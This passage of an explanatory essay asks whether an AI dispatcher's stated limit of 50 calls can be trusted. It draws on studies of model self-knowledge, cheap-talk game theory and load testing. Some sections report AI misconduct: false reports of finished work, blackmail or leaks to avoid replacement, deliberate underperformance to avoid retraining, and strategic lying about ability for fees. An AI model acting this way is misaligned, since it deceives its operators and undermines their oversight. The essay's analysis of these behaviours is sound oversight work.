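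The dispatcher's limit could be of this kind. The AI would make more mistakes above 50 calls, but only because a wrong estimate of its capacity led it to cut its work short. Buying twice the capacity would then fix the problem and seem to prove that the AI had needed it, though telling the AI that its capacity had doubled might have worked just as well. Cognition's evidence is an engineering team's observation, not a controlled experiment, and the company published no figures on how often the behaviour occurred.

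Anthropic, which develops Claude, saw the same behaviour in its own long-running agents. With Sonnet 4.5, summarising the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough. The engineers had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with handover notes, which made each run slower and more complicated. One account from the company says that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that it was gone and that the resets had become "dead weight". A county that had learned to discount its dispatcher's warnings about space would have to check, after each change of model, whether it should still do so.

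### Time, tokens and budgets

Models are also bad at predicting how long they will take. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, from a trivial program to a difficult one, and then timed them. The paper reports that models overestimate by four to seven times, but this describes only the two large commercial models. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B.

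The time estimates seem to be based on how hard a task sounds. Garikaparthi put together 11 pairs of tasks in which the one with the harder label finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly chose the slower task in only two of them. The sample is small, but that result is worse than chance. GPT-4o overestimated the time for short answers, but after longer jobs with tools it sometimes gave an estimate of 30 seconds for a run that had taken ten minutes.

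The 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex also tested how well the agents predicted the time they would need to rebuild existing programs. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code predicted an average of 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 in Codex predicted 72 and took 17.5. Claude Code's average was close mostly by luck, because both agents tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the task, and Claude Code's runs happened to last about that long. If one task took Claude Code ten times as long as another, its estimate was typically only about 1.7 times as long.

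On a wider set of tasks, counting only successful runs, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. The agents were much better at reporting how long a run had taken once it was over. They almost always reported the time correctly when they had a tool that showed it, and their errors grew when the researchers removed every mention of time from the record. A county that wants to know how long its dispatcher takes to assign a vehicle should measure the time with a clock rather than rely on the dispatcher's own estimate.

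Predictions of token use err in the opposite direction. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software repairs. Each model could inspect the software and try a few commands before estimating each stage of the work separately. All eight underestimated their use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, so even the best set of predictions accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation (0.39 squared).

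The models did worst on input tokens, the text they have to read. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the total grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps mean reading 55,000 tokens (1,000 plus 2,000 and so on up to 10,000), and twenty steps mean reading 210,000. An AI that expects twice the work to need twice the reading will greatly underestimate the total. The same would happen to a dispatcher that reread its whole log whenever a caller spoke.

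Some of this error comes from variation between runs rather than a failure of self-knowledge. Bai and colleagues ran each repair four times, and the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many as another on the same task. Before the work starts, there may be no single correct figure for the model to predict, so an honest forecast would have to be a range.

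In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, questions that needed searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. They recorded each run to its end, then replayed it to the same model one step at a time. At every step, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the models' ranges were too low more often than too high at every stage of the run. Even the best combination's ranges contained the true figure only about half the time, and better models did not reliably make better forecasts. After using 60 per cent of the budget on runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted more than 70 per cent of the time that success was feasible.

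When a model did declare a task impossible, though, the warning was useful. On runs that would have succeeded, the models wrongly said "impossible" at only 2 to 7 per cent of the steps. Stopping each run when the model declared the task impossible would have cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28 to 64 per cent.

An optimistic AI's warnings can therefore deserve more trust than its reassurances. Suppose an AI warns in half of the cases where it would fail and a tenth of those where it would succeed, and that failure and success are equally common. About 83 per cent of its warnings will be correct, but it will fail in about 36 per cent of the cases where it gives no warning. On this evidence alone, "I will err above 50" would be more credible than "I can manage 70". This reasoning depends on the AI gaining nothing by warning, and Sonnet 4.5's early stopping shows that even an honest warning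 can be a false alarm.

Lin and colleagues also compared the warehouse forecasts with a simple calculation that assumes a run will keep using storage and money at the same rate per step. The models often predicted their storage needs better than the calculation did, but the calculation was often just as good at predicting how much money they would need. Operators could make the same comparison with their own records before giving much weight to an AI's estimate of its needs.

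### Why a correction factor is not enough

The county can't correct its dispatcher's statements by subtracting a fixed amount, as you could with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. The errors vary too much, even within a single model.

OLMo3-7B's median estimate of its running time was 0.55 times the actual figure, so an operator might divide all its estimates by 0.55. Garikaparthi also reports the ratios by difficulty, and they show what would happen:

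| Difficulty of task | Estimate as a multiple of actual time | After dividing by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.15 | 2.09 |
| Easy | 1.79 | 3.25 |
| Hard | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| Very hard | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The correction improves the estimates for the harder tasks but makes those for the easier ones much worse. A correction that the county worked out at 40 calls could be wrong at 70 for the same reason.

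The direction of the error can also depend on the resource. GPT-5 greatly overestimated its running time in Garikaparthi's experiment but underestimated its token use in the one by Bai and colleagues, so an operator would be wrong to conclude that it generally overstates its needs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the tokens a job would need, which would make it take on too much, and the tokens it had left, which made it stop too early. Together, these errors could make its stated limit either too high or too low. For example, an AI dispatcher might calculate its limit by dividing the tokens available by the tokens needed per call. With 200,000 available and 4,000 per call, the correct limit is 50. If it estimates 150,000 and 2,500, it will state a limit of 60. If it estimates 100,000 and 3,000, it will state a limit of 33.

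Correcting for average bias, even perfectly, would not change the ranking of tasks, just as subtracting 25 points from the flood forecasts left the AUROC at 0.83. Training a model to assess itself can do more, but Lin and colleagues found that what small models learned on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

### Asking about effort

Perhaps researchers should ask a model about more than its confidence. People can sometimes say that a job was a struggle even when they insist they got it right. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 12 models and 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, translation and moral judgement. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated six other things, including how much effort the task had taken, how able it was to do the task and how pleasant the task was.

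Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.10 on average. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort came out ahead in enough models that luck is an unlikely explanation. Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings. Ratings of pleasantness and similar qualities added very little.

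Asking the model about effort was most informative when a task needed reasoning, while asking about confidence or ability worked better when the model only had to recall a fact. Dispatching an ambulance takes both recall and reasoning, since the AI has to remember the address and work out which ambulance can get there first.

A rating given after the work comes rather late for the county, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked some of the models to reflect before answering hard questions and let them decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28 per cent of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 32 per cent of the questions it chose to answer right. Reflecting beforehand on its confidence raised this to 35 per cent, on effort to 39, and on confidence, effort and ability together to 41.5. Even then, it was wrong on most of the questions it chose to answer.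 DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 38 to 53 per cent under the same conditions, while Gemini 3 Flash barely moved. Gemini's ratings helped predict which of its answers would be wrong, but it seldom declined to answer.

A plain average of all seven ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone. A statistical model that learned how much weight to give each rating did better, but it needed answers that someone had already marked. The county could learn such weights by comparing the dispatcher's ratings with its logged malfunctions, but it would then be relying on its own records as much as on the AI's self-knowledge.

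The effort ratings may reflect something about the model itself, such as its ability, as well as the wording of the question. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for text length and outside judgements of difficulty. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence and do not claim that the models observe their own internal states.

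An operator could ask the dispatcher to rate its effort every hour and check whether the ratings rise as open calls increase from 30 to 40. But the experiments varied the kind and difficulty of the task, not the number of tasks a model handled at once. It is still unknown whether the ratings would rise before a breakdown at 50 calls or only after it.

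## Would an AI gain by overstating its needs?

Poor self-knowledge could explain all the errors described so far. But even a dispatcher that knew its limit was exactly 70 calls might state 50 if that worked in its favour. Whether it would understate its limit depends on how the county responds to the number and on what earned the model high scores in training.

### Motive and habit

An AI has a *motive* to overstate its needs if it outputs an inflated figure because of the consequences, and would output a different one if the consequences were different. It has a *habit* of overstating them if training has left it with a tendency to output the inflated figure regardless of the consequences. The first case is like a chess program, which picks a move because of the positions it leads to. The second is like a spell checker that underlines the same surname every time, whether or not that helps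 anyone.

A motive and a habit should lead to different behaviour. Suppose the county tells the dispatcher that the equipment budget is closed until next year, so no answer can bring it more machines. If it was saying 50 to get the machines, the figure should now move towards the truth, but if 50 is a habit, the figure should stay the same. A motive should also weaken when the operators are likely to catch a false statement, while a habit is more likely to change with the wording of the question, even when nothing else is at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to rush when it judged its context window nearly full looks like a habit, because rushing didn't get it any more room.

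Training blurs the distinction between a motive and a habit, because it makes whatever scored well more common. A model that scored well by overstating its needs in training may keep doing so where it gains nothing, and the habit looks purposeful because it once served a purpose. The difference matters because a change in incentives should affect a motive straight away, but it will affect a habit only if somebody retrains the model.

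### Reasons to ask for too much

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general argument. They argued that AIs with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, because an AI can usually achieve more of any goal with more computing power, money and time.

This argument applies even if the dispatcher has no sinister goal. Suppose its only aim is to mishandle as few calls as possible, and that doubling its capacity would cost the county £300,000 a year and prevent one mishandled call every ten years. The county could probably do more good by hiring another ambulance crew. The AI would still ask for the extra capacity, even if it prevented only one mishandled call in a thousand years, because saving the county money is not part of its aim.

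An AI with this aim could still ask for the machines and truthfully say how little they would help. It has a reason to overstate its needs only if the truth would get it fewer machines and the extra ones are worth the risk that the operators will find out and stop trusting it.

Training may also reward a model for saving effort. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune, quotes two researchers who explain how. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio says that developers, for economic reasons, train models to solve problems without using too much computing, and that this implicit goal can conflict with users' instructions. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, says that models learned to write at length because the people who graded their answers preferred longer ones, which looked more thorough. Long answers cost more to produce, so developers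 then pushed the models to be concise. If they push too hard, he says, the models quietly do less than users asked.

One of Nolan's cases fits this account. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in chip maker AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code. She concluded that it had become "lazy", because it stopped reasoning early and chose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. The laziness sounds like a habit that the developer created by accident, and nothing in the case suggests that the model was trying to gain anything.

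A dispatcher that had learned to save effort could gain by understating its limit, since fewer calls mean less work. It might say that it can't take more than 50 calls. But it could also save effort by overstating its limit, accepting 70 calls and neglecting 20 of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. It reported that all 80 were done, with a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. Training could easily favour false reports of success, because a grader who doesn't check the work will give them full marks. The Fortune article contains expert opinion and individual cases, not measurements, and none of it shows a model understating its limit to avoid work.

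The county could learn something about the dispatcher's motive if the operators offered to cut its load to 35 calls instead of buying machines. That offer would satisfy an AI that wanted to save effort, but not one that wanted more machines.

A system may also lose by looking capable. If the county finds that the dispatcher can carry 70 calls, it will probably send 70, and next year it may try 90 on the same machines. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after factories that raise a worker's target whenever he beats it. A developer might also retrain a model after finding an unexpected ability, so a model would have a reason to hide what it can do if retraining would change its goals. Some models have scored low on purpose in experiments that set up this kind of situation.

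For a dispatcher, though, looking incapable is probably the greater danger. A county that hears its system can't cope with a flood may buy a different one. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites Anthropic's experiments with simulated workplaces, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The scenarios were artificial, but if the prospect of replacement influences models at all, it should usually lead them to state a higher limit.

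### Reasons to promise too much

A system that scores well whenever people use it gains by overstating its ability. Developers train many models partly on human ratings, and a user may well prefer "yes, I can do that" to an accurate "probably not", so training could teach a model to overstate its ability without anyone intending it. The overconfident forecasts in the coding experiments are consistent with this kind of training, but ordinary error would look much the same.

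The company that sells the dispatcher also has a financial interest in the limit the AI states. If the county pays per call, the company earns more when the AI states a limit of 70. If the company also sells computing capacity, it earns more when the AI states a limit of 50 and asks for twice the capacity. The company chooses the model's training and standing instructions, so its interest could shape the statement even if the model has no interests of its own.

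An AI could also overstate its needs and its ability at the same time. An AI that says "I can carry 70 calls if you double my capacity" may be exaggerating both how many machines it needs and how many calls it could handle with them. If believed, it would get more resources and be used more.

### Does a model have interests at all?

All these arguments assume that the AI consistently pursues certain results. A language model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded, and any goal it seems to have may last only while the text that prompted it remains in its input. If so, the dispatcher may have nothing to gain by overstating its needs, and its figure of 50 would be only a guess.

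Rauba and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. Economists often assume that people choose whatever serves them best, though psychologists have repeatedly shown that people don't. They reply that the assumption is a deliberate simplification, useful for predicting how incentives change behaviour. They add that it may suit AI agents better than people, because developers explicitly train agents to maximise an objective.

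This reply is more convincing about training than about the trained model. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the trained model doesn't necessarily work out what would score well and then do it. It may only have habits. An operator can reasonably use the economic models to see which behaviour the incentives favour, but should be more careful about using them to predict what a particular AI will say next.

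### What a free request can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it commits nobody to anything, and it can't be verified. The dispatcher's sentence is cheap talk if the county has no other evidence. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things.

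Suppose the AI's need for extra capacity is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means no extra machines and 1 means twice the present capacity. The AI knows the number, but the humans know only that every value is equally likely. The AI sends a message, and the humans decide how much to grant. They want the grant to equal the need, while the AI wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual grant and the grant it wants, so being 0.2 off is four times as bad as being 0.1 off. The humans know about the extra 0.1, which economists call the AI's bias.

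If the humans believe every request, an AI that needs 0.4 will ask for 0.5 and get it. Subtracting 0.1 from each request works if the AI adds 0.1 out of habit, because it will go on adding the same amount. But if it is deliberately trying to get 0.5, it will ask for 0.6 when the humans subtract 0.1 and 0.7 when they subtract 0.2. No exact figure can stay accurate, because the AI can always do better by asking for a little more.

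The humans could ignore the AI and grant 0.5, the average need. The AI would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, so the humans would have no reason to start listening. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. According to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, it is usually called a "babbling" equilibrium, and one always exists.

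A vaguer language does better. Suppose the AI can say only that its need is below some dividing line, x, or above it. After "below x", the humans grant the average of the needs in that range, x/2. After "above x", they grant (1 + x)/2. An AI whose need is exactly x must find the two grants equally good, because otherwise an AI with a need very close to x would gain by sending the wrong message. It wants x + 0.1, so this figure has to lie halfway between the grants:

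x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = 0.25 + x/2

This gives x = 0.3. The humans grant 0.15 when the AI says "below 0.3" and 0.65 when it says "above 0.3". The AI then does best by telling the truth about which side of the line it is on:

| True need | Grant the AI wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | Best message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Below 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Below 0.3 |
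| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Above 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Above 0.3 |

An AI that needs 0.25 would like to get 0.35. If it tells the truth, it gets 0.15. The only way to get more is to say that it needs "above 0.3", which brings 0.65. It tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

A third message is not possible with this bias. A rule in Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), implies that each range of needs must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. The two ranges above have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges would have to be longer than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which already add up to more than the full range of 1. Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017) derives a general condition under which three messages are possible only if the bias is less than 1/12, or about 0.083.

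The AI's bias doesn't get it any extra capacity on average. It receives 0.15 in 30 per cent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 per cent, which averages 0.5, the same as its average need. But the bias does make the grants less accurate. An AI that needs 0.9 gets only 0.65, because the humans can't tell it from one that needs 0.35.

The AI's incentive to overstate its needs leaves both sides worse off. The humans' average loss is about 0.083 if they ignore the AI, about 0.031 if it sends one of two messages, and zero if they know the truth. The AI's average loss is always 0.01 higher than theirs, so it is about 0.041 with two messages but only 0.01 if the humans know the truth. The AI would therefore be better off if it could commit to honesty in advance. It gains by overstating its needs only while the humans take its requests at face value.

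The dividing line is at 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it falls to 0.1 at a bias of 0.2 and to zero at a bias of 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the AI's messages carry no information, and the humans can do no better than grant 0.5 whatever it says.

These results depend on the AI wanting only a limited amount. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel 2007, lecture slides) states that talk can be informative only if speakers with different private information want different actions from the listener. If an AI wants as many machines as possible whatever its need, it will always send the message that brings it the most. In an example from the lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, an employer asks job applicants whether they are good workers, and they all say yes. The dispatcher that ignores the county's money is in the same position, so its request is not evidence either way about whether it needs the machines.

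Even an AI that always wants more may be believable about *which* resource it needs. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer chooses, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. In this example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the county could decide how much to spend and then ask the dispatcher whether to spend it on memory or processors. However, the seller tells the truth only because he is indifferent. Wolitzky warns that even slight preferences might determine what he says, so an AI that slightly preferred memory might always ask for it.

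Evidence can make an AI's statement of its needs credible when cheap talk can't. Sobel considers a speaker who can prove a minimum for the true value, up to the true value itself. An AI that needs 1 would then prove it. The humans would infer that any AI without such proof needs less than 1, so an AI that needs 0.9 would prove that much to avoid being taken for one that needs less. The same reasoning applies at every lower level, so the humans would conclude that an AI that offers no proof needs nothing. The dispatcher can't easily supply this kind of proof. A malfunction at 60 calls would prove that it needs more capacity only if the dispatcher could not have malfunctioned on purpose.

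The model also assumes that the humans know the AI's exact bias, which the county does not, and that the AI knows its own need. Experiments on self-knowledge suggest that a real AI dispatcher may not know its own need.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an AI that gains from being given work. A user faces a series of tasks and can do each one herself or pay the AI a fee. In their numerical version, a completed task is worth 1 to her. She always succeeds when she does it herself, but the effort takes away 0.5, leaving her with 0.5. The AI charges 0.1 and succeeds 85 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 15 per cent on hard ones, so delegating leaves her with an average of 0.75 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one. She therefore wants to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

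Only the AI knows whether a task is easy. It reports either a high or a low chance of success, and it collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some AIs in the game always report truthfully, while others are strategic and report whatever earns them the most. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how often its tasks are easy. She sees how a task turned out only if she delegated it, and she carries her opinion of the AI into the next round. Arghal and colleagues solved the game for two rounds.

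Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believes that even strategic AIs report honestly, she will blame bad luck when an AI reports a high chance of success and then fails, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic AI will therefore report a high chance on a hard task, because it collects the fee and loses no trust when it fails.

How often a strategic AI lies depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it reports a high chance of success on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it still lies on every hard task if it values the present fee enough relative to the next one. Otherwise it lies on only some of them.

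Under-reporting, in which the AI calls an easy task hard, benefits the AI only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. This is difficult to achieve because honest AIs always report a high chance on easy tasks. A low report can look as good only if the user thinks her AI is less than 50 per cent likely to be honest and strategic AIs also report a high chance on some of their hard tasks. So in this game, an AI under-reports only if it also over-reports.

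Arghal and colleagues then tested a language model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, in the AI's role. They told it its true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report. They varied how much the user trusted the AI and how much the first fee counted, and collected 3,999 usable answers. The model claimed a high chance of success on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98 per cent of the easy tasks, where the claim was true.

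The prompt described the model as strategic, allowed its report to be untrue and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that this model can work out which lie would raise its payoff and tell that lie when instructed to pursue a payoff, but not that a model would do so without the instruction.

The results also bear on whether models have stable interests, because the strength of the model's apparent motive to lie, and what affected it, changed with the wording of the prompt. The 56 per cent came from one of five versions, and the other four produced rates between 62 and 86 per cent. In one version, where the model gave only its report, the user's trust in its honesty made almost no difference to how often it lied. When it also had to predict what the user would do, it lied much more often to users who trusted it. But in all five versions, the model claimed too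 much far more often than too little.

The pattern held when the model had to judge its own chances. On multiple-choice mathematics questions outside the game, its average confidence was 82 per cent, and it got 73 per cent of the answers right. The game's incentives widened this gap from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became less informative. Outside the game, it was on average 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game the difference fell to 13.9 points.

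Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who trusted the model's reports in the 56 per cent version would lose 68 per cent of the benefit she would get from an honest AI. A user who knew exactly how often the model lied could avoid only 29 per cent of that loss, because she still couldn't tell from a high report which tasks were easy. Similarly, the humans in the cheap-talk model know the AI's bias exactly but can't work out its true need.

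### Asking for machines instead of work

The AI in the Confidence Game gains only from fees. It gets nothing for saving effort, and the user has no machines to give it. Both omissions matter because the dispatcher is asking for machines and offering to do less work without them.

Suppose instead that training has taught the AI to save effort, so that each task it avoids adds 0.15 to its payoff. With a fee of 0.1, it is 0.05 better off whenever the user does the task herself. In a single round with a user who delegates only after a high report, it would then report a low chance on every task, including the easy ones. So the difficulty of under-reporting in the original game is no reason to think the dispatcher's limit of 50 is honest.

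The game also treats each task separately, so accepting one doesn't make the next one harder. For the dispatcher, every additional call can raise the failure rate for all the others. The user in the game can't improve the AI's chances by giving it resources, whereas the county has to decide whether to give the dispatcher resources.

Reputation also affects the two kinds of false report differently. When the AI in the game falsely reports a high chance on a hard task, it fails 85 per cent of the time, and the user sees it fail. That risk can restrain an AI that wants to keep earning fees. A false low report, like a stated limit set too low, leaves no failure on the AI's record, so the fear of a visible failure gives an AI no reason to be honest if it gains from machines or from less work.

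## What can a test under extra load prove?

A load test gives the system, or a copy of it, more work than it says it can carry. The test can therefore supply the evidence that the county's daily records lack. Even if we assume for now that the AI never malfunctions on purpose, a good result and a bad result prove different amounts.

If a copy of the dispatcher handles thousands of calls with 60 open at a time and mishandles almost none of them, it can carry 60 calls, and its claim to be unsafe above 50 is wrong. If it mishandles dozens, the operators know only that it failed with those calls, instructions and machines. It might still be able to carry 60 with different instructions or machines.

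A language model can easily fail a test under extra load because of its setup rather than its capacity. Repeating the instructions helped the models that Epstein and colleagues tested, and changing a setting stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing its work inside Devin. Either problem would have looked like a real limit to a tester who tried only one setup.

The county should still take a failure seriously, because it will be using the same arrangement in a flood. Twenty-five malfunctions in 10,000 calls are a good reason to keep the load below 60, whether or not the AI was right about the cause, but they don't justify buying machines. To check the AI's claim about the cause, the operators can rent the extra computing capacity for a few days and repeat the test. If malfunctions fall only from 25 to 24, a shortage of computing capacity is probably not the cause.

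### A load test, step by step

Before the test, the operators write down what counts as a malfunction and who will judge it. Malfunctions might include sending an ambulance to the wrong address or leaving a cardiac arrest without a vehicle for more than two minutes. The operators should also log which kind of malfunction occurred each time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that either lets a self-driving car carry out a planned move or intervenes. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log shows only that it failed, and not how, an assessor can be dangerously optimistic about it even while trying to be cautious.

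Next the operators make a copy of the dispatcher. It needs the same model version, standing instructions, tools and computing capacity, but its messages go to a simulator instead of real crews. If the company that sells the dispatcher runs the model on its own machines, the county needs a right to such a copy in its contract.

The copy then works through recorded calls. The county has never had 60 calls open, so the operators combine recordings from several days. They start at 40 open calls, where they already know how the live system performs. If the copy does much worse than the live system, something is wrong with the test, and they should fix it before going on. Otherwise they go up in steps, to 45, 50, 55 and so on past 70, with fresh calls each time.

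The operators decide beforehand how many calls the copy will handle at each step and how many malfunctions they will tolerate, because someone who keeps adding calls until the figures look good will eventually pass a bad system. The test ends at the first load the copy fails, and the load just below it is the *tested bound*. The operators then set the *working limit* at or below the tested bound, perhaps five or ten calls below, to allow for errors in the test.

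Suppose the county uses 10,000 calls per step and allows up to four malfunctions. If malfunctions are independent, a system that mishandles 1 call in 1,000 will average ten per step and pass only 3 per cent of the time, while one that mishandles 1 in 5,000 will average two and pass 95 per cent of the time.

Two dispatchers both state a limit of 50 open calls. One is right, and has the failure rates given earlier (1 in 5,000 at 40 open calls, 1 in 1,000 at 50, 1 in 400 at 60 and 1 in 100 at 70). The other could carry 70. It mishandles 1 call in 10,000 at 40 and 50 open calls, 1 in 5,000 at 60 and 1 in 1,000 at 70.

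| Open calls | Chance of passing if the true limit is 50 | Chance of passing if the true limit is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | over 99% |
| 50 | 3% | over 99% |
| 60 | almost 0 | 95% |
| 70 | almost 0 | 3% |

A pass at 60 makes it almost certain that the county has the second dispatcher. But even the dispatcher that was exactly right about its limit will usually fail at 50, because a system that is only just good enough seldom passes a test this strict. Its tested bound will probably be 40 or 45, which wouldn't show that it overstated its ability.

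### Copies and shadow operation

The county can run the test on a copy without risking patients or taking its only dispatch system out of service. It can also run tests that would be impossible in a human control room, such as putting a hundred copies through a hundred different floods in one afternoon, or putting two copies through the same flood with one setting different between them.

Recorded calls are hard to use in such a test because a dispatcher's decisions change what happens next. A recorded caller answers the questions the live system asked, so if the copy asks something else, the recording contains no reply. If the live system sent vehicle 4 and the copy sends vehicle 7, vehicle 7 is no longer free for the next call. Testers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad explain that a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't necessarily show that it needed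 to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model they use. The county would therefore need simulated roads, vehicles and callers as well as recordings, and an error in the simulation could make the dispatcher look better or worse than it is.

In *shadow operation*, a copy of the system runs beside the live one and receives the same calls at the same time. Software records the copy's decisions without carrying them out, so the test uses real calls under current conditions, such as that day's road closures, without putting patients at risk.

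But the shadow copy gets only as many calls as the county does, which is 40 on an ordinary day. The operators can add recorded calls to reach 60, but the test then has some of the weaknesses of a replay. The shadow copy's mistakes also don't affect the situations it handles next. If it sends an ambulance to the wrong street, the real ambulance still arrives at the right one, and the caller doesn't ring back in a panic. Early errors in a long run can cause later ones, so shadow operation may make the system look more robust than it is.

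A copy can also face less competition for computing resources than the original. If it runs alone at the weekend, it won't encounter the queues that form when every other emergency service is using the same network. To test a claim about computing capacity, the operators should recreate that competition too.

### How many clean runs are enough?

The simplest test allows no malfunctions at all. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p) to the power of n. The operators want a system with an unacceptable rate to have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

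n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the system needs 2,995 clean runs. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 29,956.

The *rule of three* is a short cut that gives n as roughly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. It also works backwards, so after 300 clean calls the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 in 100.

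Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence in this sense means that if the failure rate were unacceptable, the test would have come out clean no more than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable.

A zero-failure test needs the fewest calls, but it rejects many good systems. A dispatcher that mishandles 1 call in 5,000, a fifth of the rate the county allows, still has a 45 per cent chance of at least one malfunction in 2,995 calls. Allowing one malfunction raises the number of calls needed to about 4,740. The test with 10,000 calls and four permitted malfunctions gives this dispatcher a 95 per cent chance of passing.

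All these figures depend on what counts as one run. Suppose the 10,000 calls come from ten simulated floods of 1,000 calls each. The county has 10,000 runs if malfunctions affect single calls at random, but only ten if the dispatcher can lose its place and misdirect every open call at once. Ten clean floods don't rule out a system that collapses in about a quarter of all floods, because such a system would still get through all ten about 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05).

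To show that the AI collapses in at most 1 flood in 100, the county needs 299 test floods without a collapse. If a call stays open for an hour on average, a flood of 1,000 calls with 70 open at a time lasts about 14 hours. One copy of the AI would take six months to finish all 299 floods, while a hundred copies would take less than two days.

### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, no realistic number of copies is enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and they could infer little about the failure rate from it.

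Butler and Finelli were more hopeful about systems that receive inputs rarely in use but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, checking the aircraft requirement takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. The dispatcher gains less than this suggests, because a copy can skip the silences in a recorded call but still needs time to process each call, and somebody has to judge the result.

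Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a failure-free record predicts. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and watches it run for T hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only a 50 per cent chance of another thousand. For a 95 per cent chance of getting through a 20-hour flood without a failure, the dispatcher would need 380 failure-free hours under flood conditions.

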